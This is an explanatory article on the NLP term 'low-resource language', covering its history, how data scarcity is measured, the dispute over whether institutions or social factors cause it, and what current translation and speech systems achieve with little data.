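# The term "low-resource language" and the dispute over why some languages have little data

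## What "low-resource" means and where the term came from

In natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing behind translation software, speech recognition and chatbots, researchers call a language "low-resource" when little text, recorded speech or software exists for training and testing systems in it. English, at the opposite extreme, is a high-resource language. Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, scored 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on the resources available for them. Of these, 6,012 scored below 10, and more than half of those 6,012 scored zero.

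A language with many speakers can still have little training text. Javanese has more than 69 million speakers and Icelandic about 320,000. Yet *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (Khanna and Li, 2025) reports that Javanese has a minimal presence on the platforms that supply training text for large language models, while Icelandic has a disproportionately large one. An engineer who reads that Javanese is low-resource learns to expect little training text, but not how many people speak the language or why so little of what they say and write has become data. Icelandic could also be called low-resource, since it has little data compared with English, but the label would obscure how much data its small population has accumulated.

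### What counts as a resource

Systems that learn from data learn a language from examples in a corpus, a collection of machine-readable text or speech. To train a language model, engineers run it over a corpus and repeatedly adjust it until it predicts the next word well. If the corpus holds only a few thousand sentences, much of the language's vocabulary appears once or never, so the model has little or no evidence of how those words are used.

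Raw text is enough for that kind of training, but many tasks need labelled data, to which people have added the answers the system should learn. A speech recogniser learns from recordings with their transcripts, and a topic classifier learns from articles that somebody has already sorted. Machine translation uses parallel data, which consists of sentences paired with their translations. Forcada (2006), in *Open-source machine translation*, estimated that a purely statistical translation system needs hundreds of thousands or millions of words of parallel text, and thought this quite hard to obtain for small languages.

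Dictionaries and grammars are also resources, as are benchmarks, the fixed test sets that researchers use to compare systems. Massoud and Ahmadi point out that without a benchmark, nobody can verify a developer's claim that a model supports a language. People are resources too. In *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, Nigatu and colleagues (2024) found NLP papers that cited shortages of native speakers, linguists and researchers.

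A language can also lack software, which outsiders tend to forget. *Several directions for minority languages computerization* (Berment, 2002) describes what it took to start computerizing Lao, a language with about 4 million speakers in Laos and more than 10 million in Thailand. Lao is written without spaces between words, so a program has to find the word boundaries before anyone can look a word up. Some vowels are written before the consonant, which complicates sorting a dictionary. Unicode, the standard that assigns every character a code, included Lao, but Berment could not find working Unicode fonts for it. The project's first dictionary held 1,038 words, taken from a word-processor file of a printed one. Lao's situation was common, as Microsoft Office then had proofing tools for only 48 of the world's more than 6,800 languages.

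These shortages make each other worse. Someone who wants a corpus but has only printed books must scan them, and scanning software interprets unclear letters according to the language it was designed for. Software designed for another language can therefore introduce errors into the corpus. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (Keet and Khumalo, 2023) gives the example of the isiZulu word *wena*, which such software may "correct" to the English *wend*.

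Which shortage matters most depends on the method. Until the 1990s, most NLP systems used rules that people wrote by hand. The field then moved to statistics computed from text, a change that Magueresse and colleagues describe in the survey *Low resource Languages*. A few speakers who understood their language's grammar well could build a useful rule-based system, and Forcada still recommended that approach for small languages in 2006. Their expertise was less useful for statistical methods than a large amount of text. The terms for languages with little data developed during this change.

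### From "low-density" to "low-resource"

American machine translation researchers at first called these languages "low-density". The phrase appears in the full title of a conference paper by Jones and Havrilla (1998), *Twisted pair grammar*, on building translation systems quickly. Maxwell (2006), writing to the Corpora mailing list, traced the term to testimony before the US Congress in the late 1980s, where it seemed to mean languages without large enrolments in college classes. Another researcher in the same discussion, Ed Kenschaft, reported that colleagues had tired of explaining that it "had nothing to do with density" and had switched to "scarce-resource". Krauwer (2006), replying, preferred "Technologically Challenged Languages".

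Researchers in Europe had started with the term "minority language". SALTMIL, a group working on speech and language technology for such languages, used it for any language with fewer resources than the major ones, and Berment did the same. This stretched the ordinary meaning of "minority". Harold Somers, whom Maxwell quotes, proposed keeping "minority" for languages with few speakers and using "minor" for those with few engineering resources. By his definitions, Hindi and Urdu were minor languages but not minority languages worldwide.

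Meanwhile two researchers tried to measure a language's resources instead of describing them with adjectives. Steven Krauwer proposed the Basic Language Resource Kit, or BLARK, in a paper for a 2003 conference in Moscow, *The Basic Language Resource Kit (BLARK) as the First Milestone*. Nemlar, a project that drew up *The BLARK for Arabic*, adopted a definition of the kit as the minimal set of resources needed to do any research or teaching on a language's technology. According to Keet and Khumalo, Krauwer listed the tasks, the modules and the data each one needs, estimated the availability of every item on a ten-point scale, and added up the results. The kit is appealing because it sets a minimum, so one can ask whether Javanese meets it without asking how far Javanese trails English.

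Berment's 2004 doctoral thesis similarly gave each language a single mark out of 20 for how well computers serve it. Chantal Enguehard, a computer scientist at Nantes, set out the cut-offs in a 2006 message to the Corpora list. A language with fewer than 10 points is a "pi-language", one with more than 14 is a "tau-language", and anything between is a "mu-language". Later researchers also relied on counts, including Joshi and colleagues, who sorted languages into six classes. The English translation of the lowest grade's name caught on, though the Greek letters did not.

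That rendering was "under-resourced". Enguehard chaired a 2005 workshop near Paris on NLP for under-resourced languages, and Berment helped select the papers. The workshop's examples were Wolof in Senegal and Breton in France. The call for papers, which Schiffman (2005) forwarded to a language-policy list, included a cause in its definition of the term: "for political and economic reasons they lack sufficient resources". The idea that politics produced the scarcity was therefore part of this definition twenty years before Khanna and Li, rather than a recent correction to a neutral technical term.

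For some time there was no standard term. A 2005 workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main scholarly society, had a track on "languages with scarce resources". On 28 March 2006 Forcada searched Google for the competing terms and got 885,000 results for "minority languages", 93,100 for "lesser-used languages", 212 for "under-resourced languages" and 17 for "less-resourced languages". Search counts are crude, and lawyers and sociologists also write about minority languages, but the terms containing "resourced" were clearly used mainly by specialists. Forcada's list did not include "low-resource". A year later a member of a forum on African language technology, signing as Gerhard (2007), asked where to find a discussion of how "resource-scarce", "low-resourced" and "less-resourced" differ.

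According to Massoud and Ahmadi, Anil Kumar Singh used the term "L-languages" in 2008 for languages that are less studied, less resourced, less computerised and less privileged. "Less privileged" reintroduced social standing, and Singh named a lack of social and political recognition as a central barrier to progress. Singh also noted that even a language scholars have described thoroughly may be short of data if their descriptions are not machine-readable.

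The definition that spread furthest came from Besacier, Barnard and colleagues (2014), in *Automatic speech recognition for under-resourced languages*. Keet and Khumalo quote it and estimate that hundreds of papers repeat it in some form. A language qualifies if it has some or all of four features: no unique writing system or stable spelling, a limited presence on the web, a lack of linguistic expertise, and a lack of electronic resources such as corpora, transcribed speech and pronunciation dictionaries. Forcada's 2006 definition of a "minor language" had listed all four in nearly the same words and order, after two features that the 2014 definition leaves out: a small number of speakers and use "far from normality". Forcada explained the second as speaking the language more at home than in school or commerce, and as discrimination, political neglect, under-funding, bans and repression.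 Dropping the number of speakers made sense, since a language can have as many speakers as Hindi and still lack resources, but dropping the social conditions removed any indication of why a language lacks them.

By 2014, "low-resource" was in use alongside the older term "under-resourced". Gales, Knill and Ragni (2014) presented *Speech recognition and keyword spotting for low-resource languages*, a paper on work for the US intelligence programme Babel, at a workshop on "under-resourced languages". Many authors use the two terms interchangeably. But while "low-resource" describes only a quantity, "under-resourced" implies that a language has less than it should, which raises the question of who should have supplied the rest.

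Magueresse and colleagues reserve the term for languages to which statistical methods "cannot be directly applied because of data scarcity". On that definition, a language can become low-resource without losing any texts if the prevailing methods begin to need more data. Other authors set no threshold. Hämäläinen (2021), in *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!*, complained that the field had never defined the term and used it for anything other than English. The first complaint is a little unfair to Krauwer, Berment and Besacier, who had all defined something close to it. Massoud and Ahmadi's figures support the second. Of 80,314 papers in the ACL's archive up to July 2026, they found 4,789 whose title or abstract describes a language as low-resource or something similar. Those papers apply the description to 1,073 languages, with anything from a few hundred speakers to over a billion.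 A language model sorted the papers, so the counts are approximate, but sorting errors could not plausibly account for such a wide range.

### The word, the cause and the remedy

Disputes about the term conflate three independent claims. The first is that "low-resource" is misleading, because it is vague or because it makes a shortage of data sound like a property of the language. The second is that institutions such as governments, companies and universities caused the shortage. The third concerns the remedy, which may or may not be investment.

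Authors combine these three claims in different ways. Hämäläinen, a native speaker of Finnish, rejects the term "low-resource" for Finnish, which has about 5 million speakers, and tells colleagues who lack data to "get up and gather the data". That advice does not depend on who caused the gap. Keet and Khumalo also find the term too coarse, but their experience makes them wary of that simple remedy, because a funded project may still find too few translators, or translators who do not know the subject. Khanna and Li make all three claims: the label repeats a colonial habit of treating African and Asian languages as deficient, colonial and commercial power produced the gap, and "adding more data" is not a sufficient answer. They want language communities to govern the datasets and share in the revenue. A reader could accept their history and still think paying for data works well, or dislike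 the term without accepting that history.

The causal claim needs the most clarification before anyone can test it. Khanna and Li cite Adebara and Abdul-Mageed for the view that many African languages are low-resource because Western institutions failed to invest in digital infrastructure, not because the languages are inherently deficient. It is easy to accept that they aren't deficient, since nothing in the grammar of Javanese, for example, keeps it off the web. The serious alternatives to the institutional explanation are social: few speakers, little tradition of writing, low incomes, or speakers who write in another language. To differ from these, the institutional explanation has to mean that the data would exist if a named institution had acted differently.

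Blaming Western institutions for missing data requires identifying a particular body, such as an education ministry, broadcaster or search company, and something different it could have done at the time with the money and technology it had. It also requires specifying what kind of data is missing and how much. If every member of a community of 300 wrote 200 words a day, they would produce about 22 million words in a year. With translations, that would have been ample for the statistical systems Forcada described in 2006, but it is tiny compared with the trillions of words used to train a large language model. An institution could therefore be to blame for the lack of a translation corpus in a small language but not for the lack of a chatbot.

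The test can also be too easy to pass. Almost any missing corpus would exist if some rich organisation had paid for it. Norway's sovereign wealth fund could have paid for a Javanese corpus, but it would be odd to call the fund the cause of its absence. So the claim also needs a reason to have expected the organisation to act, such as a legal duty or a record of paying for corpora in comparable languages. Conversely, the test can miss institutional causes if we don't look far enough back. A school system that punishes children for speaking their parents' language reduces the number of speakers, and that small number then looks like an ordinary cause. But counting every past policy as institutional makes the claim almost impossible to refute, while counting only technology companies' decisions since the 1990s may miss most of what happened.

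Nobody can rerun history, so the evidence has to come from comparing similar languages that institutions treated differently, or one language before and after an institution intervened. For Icelandic and Javanese, that means finding out who acted for Icelandic, whether Javanese had anyone with similar means and responsibilities, and whether Javanese speakers would have written much more in Javanese if given the chance.

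## The case for keeping the term and for ordinary causes of scarcity

The simplest defence of the term "low-resource" is that it describes a shortage of data and leaves the cause open. Engineers choosing a method need to know how much data a language has, because the amount determines which techniques will work. They also apply the term to English. *A Survey on Recent Approaches for Natural Language Processing in Low-Resource Scenarios* (Hedderich, Lange and colleagues, 2020) includes specialised subjects and unusual tasks for which little English training data exists, and nobody concludes from this that English is deficient.

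### A shortage that engineers can measure

A language can have plenty of one kind of data and little of another, so Hedderich and colleagues consider the availability of three kinds separately: labelled data for the task, unlabelled text in the language, and auxiliary data that could make up for missing labels, such as a dictionary or labelled data in another language.

Suppose a developer wants software that finds place names in Yorùbá news but has no labelled articles. If the developer has plenty of Yorùbá text and a list of places, a program can label every match automatically. If the developer has Yorùbá–English parallel data, an existing English system can label the English side, and each label can be copied to the matching Yorùbá word. If neither is available, somebody has to label articles by hand. The developer could not tell which method to use from the term "low-resource" alone,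 but that is a reason to add detail to the term rather than drop it.

Hedderich and colleagues found no agreed amount of labelled data below which a setting counts as low-resource. For part-of-speech tagging, which marks each word as a noun, a verb and so on, one team gave its annotators two hours and got 1,000 to 2,000 labelled words. For text generation, another team described 350,000 labelled examples as low-resource. Hedderich and colleagues therefore treat resources as a spectrum and ask researchers to test their methods at several data sizes. Older methods beat neural networks on very small datasets, but a few hundred labelled examples can be enough for neural networks to do better.

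Translation researchers use firmer cut-offs. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), on Meta's project to translate among 200 languages, counts a language as low-resource if fewer than a million sentence pairs are publicly available between it and any other language in the set. By that rule, 150 of the 200 are low-resource. The rule includes pairs with languages other than English because many African languages, for example, have more text paired with French. *Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2021), a survey, found that recent papers tended to set the limit at half a million pairs, and at 100,000 for "extremely low-resource". *SMOL* (2025), a paper by Caswell, Nielsen and colleagues on a Google collection of professional translations, instead applies the term to every language beyond the first hundred or so that most web crawls and translation services support.

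The best-known classification uses two counts. Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020), in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, counted the labelled datasets that two large catalogues listed for each of 2,485 languages, and used Wikipedia pages as a proxy for unlabelled text. They sorted the languages into six classes:

| Class | Name | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
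| 0 | The Left-Behinds | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | Cherokee, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | Zulu, Irish | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | Indonesian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | The Underdogs | Russian, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | The Winners | English, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

The names are not neutral, but the classes help show what work each language needs next. Hebrew has plenty of text and mainly needs people to label it. Warlpiri has almost no text, so a method that learns from unlabelled text has too little to learn from. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for language models, treats the classes as out of date because they underrate several languages whose position has changed since 2020. An advantage of basing the label on a count is that anyone can update it by counting the data again.

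The million-pair cut-off is useful because it predicts translation quality. In *Omnilingual MT*, Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) compared the amount of parallel data with translation quality for 1,560 languages. Quality changed clearly at about a million sentence pairs, and again at about 40,000, which is roughly a Bible plus one other source. They now call a language mid-resource above a million pairs, low-resource between 40,000 and a million, extremely low-resource below 40,000, and zero-resource below 1,000. There are exceptions in both directions. For example, a few languages with more than a million pairs are still translated badly, perhaps because the text is poor or covers a single subject.

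The term also helps researchers find methods. For *Overcoming Data Scarcity in Generative Language Modelling for Low-Resource Languages*, McGiff and Nikolov (2025) searched for "low-resource language", "minority language" and "endangered language", and ended up with 54 studies covering 295 languages. A researcher working on Khmer can use that literature to learn a technique first tried on Bengali.

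Khanna and Li reasonably object that a reader may take "low-resource" to describe a fact of nature. They add that the term makes the languages seem to need help from institutions that are already well resourced. Specialists also use the term for English medical text, which suggests that they don't take it as a fact of nature, but ministers and donors are not specialists. The defence of the term is therefore good for a technical paper but much weaker for a funding proposal, because an engineer can pick a method without knowing why the data is missing, while a donor who wants to end the shortage needs to know the cause.

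### Scarcity that no funder chose

Much of the shortage would exist even if no company or government had ever neglected a language, because most languages have few speakers. *Langues en danger et multilinguisme numérique* (2024) cites an estimate by the linguist David Crystal that half of the world's languages have fewer than 10,000 speakers, and another by Jacques Leclerc that 94% of people speak one of the 74 most spoken languages. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) plotted 6,420 languages by population and vitality and found that many were either small and endangered or stable with a small or medium-sized population.

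A language with many speakers may also have little data because it is mainly spoken, and conversation produces no text for a web crawler to collect. Mandinka has 1.35 million speakers and official status in Senegal and The Gambia, and people of all ages think well of it. Yet Kornai (2013), in *Digital Language Death*, put literacy in Mandinka below 1% and found that the trial Mandinka Wikipedia had attracted no native speakers.

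People who write the same language may not agree on how to spell it. This makes a small corpus effectively smaller, because when a word is spelled three ways, a model has fewer examples of each spelling. Meta's speech recognition project, *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025), paid for new recordings with transcripts, aiming for an hour of speech from each of ten people per language in some 350 to 400 languages. Inconsistent spelling was among the most frequent faults in the transcripts. Some fluent speakers were not comfortable writing their language, so typists did it for them, or somebody typed up handwritten notes later. For some languages, the contractors could not find enough suitable speakers in time.

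Migration also makes translators scarce. As Alastruey and colleagues describe, young people leave the countryside to work and study in cities, where they become fluent in a national language and often English but lose some of their parents' language. The older people who know that language best usually speak the national language, not English, as their second language. A project translating from English may therefore find few people who know both languages well.

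Finally, people who could write in a language may prefer another. Norwegian has two official written forms, Bokmål and Nynorsk, and Bokmål has about seven times as many users. Kornai crawled Norwegian websites and found 1,620 million words of Bokmål but only 26 million of Nynorsk, a ratio of about 62 to 1. Because government bodies publish in both forms, Kornai estimated that Nynorsk made up well under 1% of what ordinary users wrote. Norway is rich and well connected, and its government supports Nynorsk, so neglect is an unlikely explanation. The Norwegian case shows that official support does not guarantee text, but switching between two ways of writing Norwegian is much easier than switching from Mandinka to French, so it does not show that Mandinka speakers have made a similar choice.

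These causes are ordinary in that nobody had to decide against collecting data, but they may still have institutional roots. Whether people can read Mandinka depends partly on which language their schools use to teach reading, and a person who writes only in French may be following school policy more than taste. *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (2026), a paper on the Hakka language, suggests a sensible way to separate the cases. It locates marginalisation not in all switching to another language, but in the extra switching people do because the technology works badly in the language they would have preferred to use. One can likewise ask whether people would write a language if someone had taught them to. For Nynorsk, the state has removed most of the obstacles and the preference looks real, but Mandinka's literacy rate doesn't show what people would choose if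 they had been taught to write it.

### Kornai's forecast of digital language death

Kornai used these social causes to make a forecast. Kornai counts a language as digitally alive if native speakers use it to communicate online; an archive of recordings is not enough. In 2012 and 2013, Kornai collected data on 8,426 languages, including extinct and invented ones, and sorted them into four classes. "Thriving" and "vital" languages are in active digital use. A "heritage" language, such as Sanskrit, has digital material but no native speakers communicating in it online, and a "still" language has no detectable digital life.

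Kornai started with clear examples of each class. For the thriving class, he took the 16 languages with the most support in Microsoft and Apple products and in free spellcheckers. The vital examples came from 84 languages in clear daily use online, and the still examples from 6,541 for which no source showed any digital activity. He then trained a statistical classifier (multinomial logistic regression) on these examples and used it to sort every other language. Its features included the number of speakers, the amount of text that a web crawl had found, and the size of the Wikipedia edition without very short articles. Volunteers had used software to generate thousands of these, and excluding them moved the Wikipedia in Volapük, an invented language, from 37th place to 163rd.

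EGIDS was the most useful feature. It is a 13-level scale of language vitality, from international to extinct, that covers both official use and transmission to children. Wikipedia quality came next, then the number of native speakers. The number of archived texts made almost no difference. Since EGIDS includes official use, its top ranking doesn't show that social causes outweigh institutional ones.

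By the most generous count, about 420 languages were digitally alive or might become so, and the classifiers labeled over 8,000 as neither. Kornai wrote that clever policies could not prevent this loss because "the deed is already done". He expected that perhaps 2,500 languages would still have speakers in a century, but that only about 250 would survive digitally.

The classifier separated living from dead languages with about 95% to 100% accuracy on examples held back from its training. Kornai had also picked those examples as clear cases, so the test shows that the classes are consistent but not that a "still" language will remain still. Kornai had data for only a single moment and so could not estimate how likely a language was to go online later. The study also left out mobile phones for lack of data, a serious gap for languages whose speakers may never own a computer.

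Later counts support Kornai's view of the size of the divide. Khanna and Li cite a 2022 study by Simons and colleagues that found full digital support for only 33 languages. In their own analysis, they classify 27% of languages as "Invisible Giants", which have above-median vitality but below-median digital presence. Most of these can't be "spoken by millions", as Khanna and Li describe them, because the group has about 2,000 members and Hedderich and colleagues report just over 310 languages with at least a million native speakers. Many of the "giants" must be healthy languages with modest populations, and their small size remains a plausible reason for their having little data.

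It is harder to say whether the divide is narrowing. Ethnologue, a reference work on the world's languages, grades their digital support, but *M-GATE* warns that grades from different editions are not comparable because the list of tools behind them keeps growing. Earlier warnings about particular languages also need care. *Are Multilingual Language Models an Off-ramp for Under-resourced Languages?* (2025) cites a 2012 survey that put at least 21 European languages in danger of "digital extinction" and found hardly any technological support for Icelandic. Khanna and Li now use Icelandic as their example of a small language with an unusually large digital presence. Icelandic may already have had the text in 2012, even without the software, but its lack of software then was evidently a poor guide to its future.

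### How much could the speakers write?

Some arithmetic helps to show when population is a sufficient explanation. The writing and translation rates below are illustrative, not measured.

If one person in ten in a community of 5,000 publicly writes 100 words a day in the local language, the community produces 50,000 words a day, or about 18 million a year. According to Kornai, the preferred amount of text for Google's translation service in 2013 was a billion words per language, which this community would need about 55 years to write. At 500 words a page, a year's writing would fill 36,500 web pages. Khanna and Li put Common Crawl, a web archive that supplies training text for many language models, at roughly 300 billion pages. Even if all 5,000 people wrote 200 words every day, their year's output would equal about one page for every 400,000 in the archive.

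A useful translation system needs much less text. The million sentence pairs at which Alastruey and colleagues saw quality change would contain about 15 million words, at 15 words a sentence. A translator who completes 2,000 words a day, 250 days a year, would need 30 years to produce them, and a team of ten would need three. The lower threshold of 40,000 pairs would take one translator about 14 months. Speech data takes even less work to collect. Most languages for which Keren and colleagues had at least ten hours of transcribed recordings reached a basic standard of accuracy, and ten villagers could record ten hours in a morning, although transcribing them would take longer. The size of this community therefore explains why no large language model can learn its language well from local writing alone. It also makes good translation expensive, but it hardly explains the lack of a speech corpus.

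At the same rates, 30 million speakers would write about 110 billion words a year and pass the first billion in under four days. If only one speaker in a thousand wrote 100 words a day, they would still produce more than a billion words in a year.

Igbo has over 31 million speakers and Yorùbá over 50 million. *NaijaNLP* (Inuwa-Dutse, 2025), a survey of research on Nigeria's three largest languages, reports that digital resources for both remain limited even though both have a substantial literature that nobody has digitised. The number of speakers can't explain this shortage. If developers have access to less than a billion words of Igbo text, then either fewer than one speaker in a thousand regularly writes Igbo in public, or people write it and the text does not reach a corpus. The first possibility could still be a matter of habit, but such a widespread habit would itself need explaining.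 The undigitised literature is evidence for the second.

### What current systems achieve with little data

The label would lose much of its purpose if new models could work without data in each language. They need far less than older systems did, mainly because of transfer. A multilingual model learns many languages with one set of parameters, so patterns it learns from one can help with another, especially a close relative. A model that has learned Portuguese has already learned much that applies to Galician. Alastruey and colleagues found that some languages with fewer than 1,000 sentence pairs were translated as well as languages with far more, and they suspect that these low-data languages are close relatives of high-resource ones.

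A little well-chosen data helps too. *SMOL* contains about 52,000 words of translation per language pair. Caswell and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash extra training on it and an earlier word list. Across 80 language pairs, the model's average score rose from 35.6 to 39.4 on chrF, a 0-to-100 measure of how closely a translation's characters match those of a human translation. Putting ten carefully selected examples in the prompt instead produced a little over half of that gain. These are real improvements from so little data, but speakers can't judge from a four-point rise whether the translations are good enough to use.

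The amount of data still matters a great deal in speech recognition. Keren and colleagues built a system that covers more than 1,600 languages, including over 500 that no earlier recogniser had supported. It got no more than roughly one character in ten wrong for 95% of the 1,130 languages with at least ten hours of transcribed speech, compared with 36% (195) of the 546 languages with less. *LoASR-Bench* (2026), a test of speech models on 25 languages, also found much higher error rates for languages with under an hour of data.

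Keren and colleagues also tested the recogniser on 32 languages that they had left out of its training. When they gave it ten recorded sentences with transcripts as examples, it got 14.4% of characters wrong, compared with 26.3% for the best version without examples. That is an impressive result from ten sentences, but half of the 32 were high-resource languages, so the average may be too optimistic for a language with few recordings and no close relatives.

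Results also depend heavily on the kind of speech. In the same experiments, one version of the recogniser got 2.9% of characters wrong on a test set of mainly religious recordings, but 20.3% on the spontaneous speech the team had commissioned. The two sets cover different languages, which probably explains some of the gap. But others have found a similar gap. *SraVaani 1.0* (2026), a study of speech recognition for Indian languages, reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash got 8.7% of words wrong on clean recordings of Hindi, and an average of 53.2% on a collection of spontaneous Indian speech.

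Transfer from other languages was not enough for speech recognition in Bambara, a West African language. *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (2026) found that multilingual models with no Bambara in their training data performed badly, while Meta's models, whose training data included a very small amount, did far better. The top-ranked system still got 47.5% of words wrong. A little Bambara data helped more than a large amount of data in other languages, which supports the engineers who want a term for the lack of such data.

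Claims about how many languages a translation system covers need similar care. Alastruey and colleagues presented the first system to support more than 1,600 languages, and tested it on the Gospel of John because the Bible exists in so many of them. They estimate that about 130 of 1,560 languages translate into English at a "good" level, and about 440 at a "passable" level or better, meaning that most sentences keep their core meaning. The earlier *No Language Left Behind* model reached a passable level for 221. Doubling that number in a few years is a large advance, but more than two-thirds of the tested languages remain below passable, even on a kind of text the model was trained on. Translating into these languages is harder. The output was better than near-random for about 1,200 of them, but the team says that no automatic measure can judge whether it is grammatical or natural.

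Only speakers can judge the translations, and they have checked very few of them. The human evaluation covered 57 translation directions, such as Spanish to Tzotzil. The new model beat the strongest alternative in 44 of them and averaged 3.38 out of 5, compared with 2.67. Public tests are also limited. Massoud and Ahmadi list models that are claimed to support more than 1,800 languages, but the broadest of the nine benchmarks in their index covers 204.

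One of the failures was Kanuri, which is spoken around Lake Chad. Kornai had used it as an example of a digitally still language. It had 3.76 million speakers in 2013 and its own radio and television broadcasts, but a web crawl had found only three documents, with fewer than 5,000 words in total. Since then an African data project has recorded speech in Central Kanuri, its main dialect. Yet evaluators mostly gave both Meta's model and the alternative the lowest possible mark for translations from Hausa into Central Kanuri in Arabic script.

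## The objection that the term is too vague, and more exact descriptions

"Low-resource" accurately describes Central Kanuri, but a developer can't tell from the term what to work on next. Some critics see this vagueness as the term's main fault. They want writers to say what a language is missing, either with a more specific word or with a number.

### What researchers mean by the term

*The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, by Nigatu and colleagues, examines how researchers use the term. They found 868 papers with "low-resource" or "under-resource" in the title or abstract, drawn from the main computational linguistics venues and two speech conferences. They sorted 541 of these by hand, then closely read a random sample of 150 papers from 2017 to 2023 that dealt with real low-resource languages.

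In about 65% of the papers sorted, the term described languages, and in 27% it described tasks or subjects with little labelled data. In 12%, the researchers had simulated scarcity, for example by using only a small part of the data for a language that has plenty. (Some papers did more than one of these.) Simulation is a convenient way to test a method, but even a small sample of German comes from a language with standard spelling and a working keyboard, which a language with little text may lack.

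The papers about languages gave four kinds of reasons for using the label. The first is socio-political, such as poverty or a language's absence from schools, government and the media. The second is what Nigatu and colleagues call resources, which are speakers, linguists, researchers, and access to devices and online platforms. The third is "artifacts", the datasets, software and descriptions of the language that people make from those resources. The fourth is agency, the community's say in what people build for its language.

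Even papers that used data as their criterion meant different kinds of data. Labelled data was the most common, at 39.8%, compared with 6.9% for text available online and 1.7% for digitised text. One paper chose languages with about 10,000 Bible verses or fewer.

Agency can also change how much data researchers can use. A project on speech synthesis for Kanien'kéha, the Mohawk language, had 24 hours of recordings. Community members said it would be inappropriate to use the voices of speakers who had died, which left 3.46 hours from one living speaker. A catalogue could list either figure as the amount of Kanien'kéha speech, but the researchers could use only the smaller amount.

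Nigatu and colleagues argue that these aspects are causally linked. Politics affects how many people speak a language and what equipment they have, which limits the data and software they can produce. Policy can also directly affect knowledge of a language through what schools teach. These links are plausible, but the evidence for them is a reading of the literature on six languages. Nigatu and colleagues describe their study as qualitative and did not try to measure how strong each link is.

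### Naming what is missing

Cherokee and Kalaallisut, the official language of Greenland, show why a single label can mislead a funder. Joshi and colleagues put both in class 1, the Scraping-Bys. Cherokee has around 2,000 speakers among some 300,000 Cherokee people, and Ethnologue rates it endangered. Yet it has better digital support than Kalaallisut, with several kinds of tools and some speech processing. Kalaallisut has fewer digital tools, although it has about 50,000 speakers, Greenland's schools teach in it, and Greenland's government can pay to develop it.

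Nigatu and colleagues conclude that Cherokee most needs new speakers, and that collecting more data from its few existing speakers may not help much. They suggest more digital data for Kalaallisut. Both recommendations are sensible, but neither follows from the class the two languages share.

Their title refers to Zeno's paradox, in which Achilles never catches a tortoise that had a head start, because the tortoise has always moved on by the time he reaches its last position. Languages with little data are similarly chasing a standard that English keeps raising. A specific term gives them a target that stays put, since anyone can check whether a language now has a spellchecker. Nigatu and colleagues collected or coined these terms:

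| What is in question | Suggested term | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth | low-affluence | Native speakers in each country multiplied by its national income per head |
| Political standing | politically-disadvantaged | Political forces keep the language out of mainstream media and government communications |
| Speakers | safe to extinct | Six-point scale |
| Web presence | low-web resource | Little text or presence online |
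| Experts | expert-constrained | Few linguists or researchers |
| Writing | oral, non-native orthography, native orthography | Whether the language has a writing system, and of what type |
| Description | undocumented to superlative | Six-point scale of how much documentation exists and how good it is |
| Data | class 0 to class 5 | Joshi and colleagues' classes |
| Software | still to thriving | Five-level scale of digital support |

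Some of these terms are much more exact than others. "Expert-constrained" has no cut-off, so it is hardly less vague than "low-resource". "Low-affluence" has a formula, but it gives the same result for a million speakers in a country with an income of $1,000 per head as for 20,000 speakers in a country with $50,000 per head. "Politically-disadvantaged" includes a cause in its definition, so anyone who applies it has to show that politics kept the language from being broadcast. There is no term for a lack of agency.

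In a doctoral research plan, *In Data or Invisible*, Mbengue (2026) objects that qualitative criteria such as "less studied" are hard to measure. Specific terms are also awkward in a study of a hundred languages, each with its own shortages. Nigatu and colleagues concede this and ask researchers to at least define "low-resource" in such papers. This modest step would solve most of the problem for readers of technical papers.

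### Gathering data instead of complaining

Hämäläinen's *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!* also starts from the term's vagueness, but blames researchers for hiding behind it. Papers have described tasks in Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Dutch as low-resourced, and Hämäläinen suspects that some did so to make mediocre work look more interesting. Pirinen keeps a tongue-in-cheek list of similar cases in *an informal survey into meanings of the word 'low-resource'*, including a paper on recognising names in Spanish, Dutch, German, Hindi and Indonesian. Pirinen thinks such usage inflates the term at the expense of languages that have no data and "probably cannot have" it, such as one with a few thousand mostly second-language speakers and no settled spelling.

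Hämäläinen argues that data nearly always exists for a language with millions of speakers. Finnish speakers produce television, novels and doctoral theses in Finnish every year. Researchers can crawl the web or copy labels from another language. Some labelled collections already exist but are kept on a researcher's hard drive, or can be searched online but not downloaded. In such cases "low-resource" is an excuse for not doing the work or not sharing it.

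Hämäläinen found that endangered languages differ greatly from one another. Skolt Sami has about 300 speakers but has an extensive digital dictionary, software that analyses its word forms, and professional interpreters. The Komi Republic in Russia translates all Russian legal texts into Komi, and a local laboratory aligns the translations with the originals to make parallel data.

Languages such as Skolt Sami and Komi have problems that a bigger corpus would not solve. Unicode allows more than one way to encode some letters, so a computer can treat two copies of a Skolt Sami word as different words even though they look identical on screen. Unicode also lacks some letters of an older Komi alphabet. Errors in these languages' dictionaries and corpora go uncorrected for longer because fewer people check them.

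Hämäläinen's advice to collect data suits Finnish and Dutch well, but it assumes that the text exists, or that a researcher with some money can find people to write it. *AI4D* (2021), on a programme to build datasets for African languages, describes how hard it was to find linguists and translators who knew the current state of a language. People who held existing data were often wary of giving it away. Speech synthesis needs one voice throughout, so when an actor dropped out, the team sometimes had to restart the recording.

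Researchers elsewhere report the same difficulty. Respondents to a survey for *Building Better* (2024) said it was hard or impossible to find fluent speakers on the platforms where researchers usually hire people to label data, so they relied on personal connections instead. They also complained of too little funding, so money was part of their problem, but a larger budget would not make Warlpiri speakers available on those platforms.

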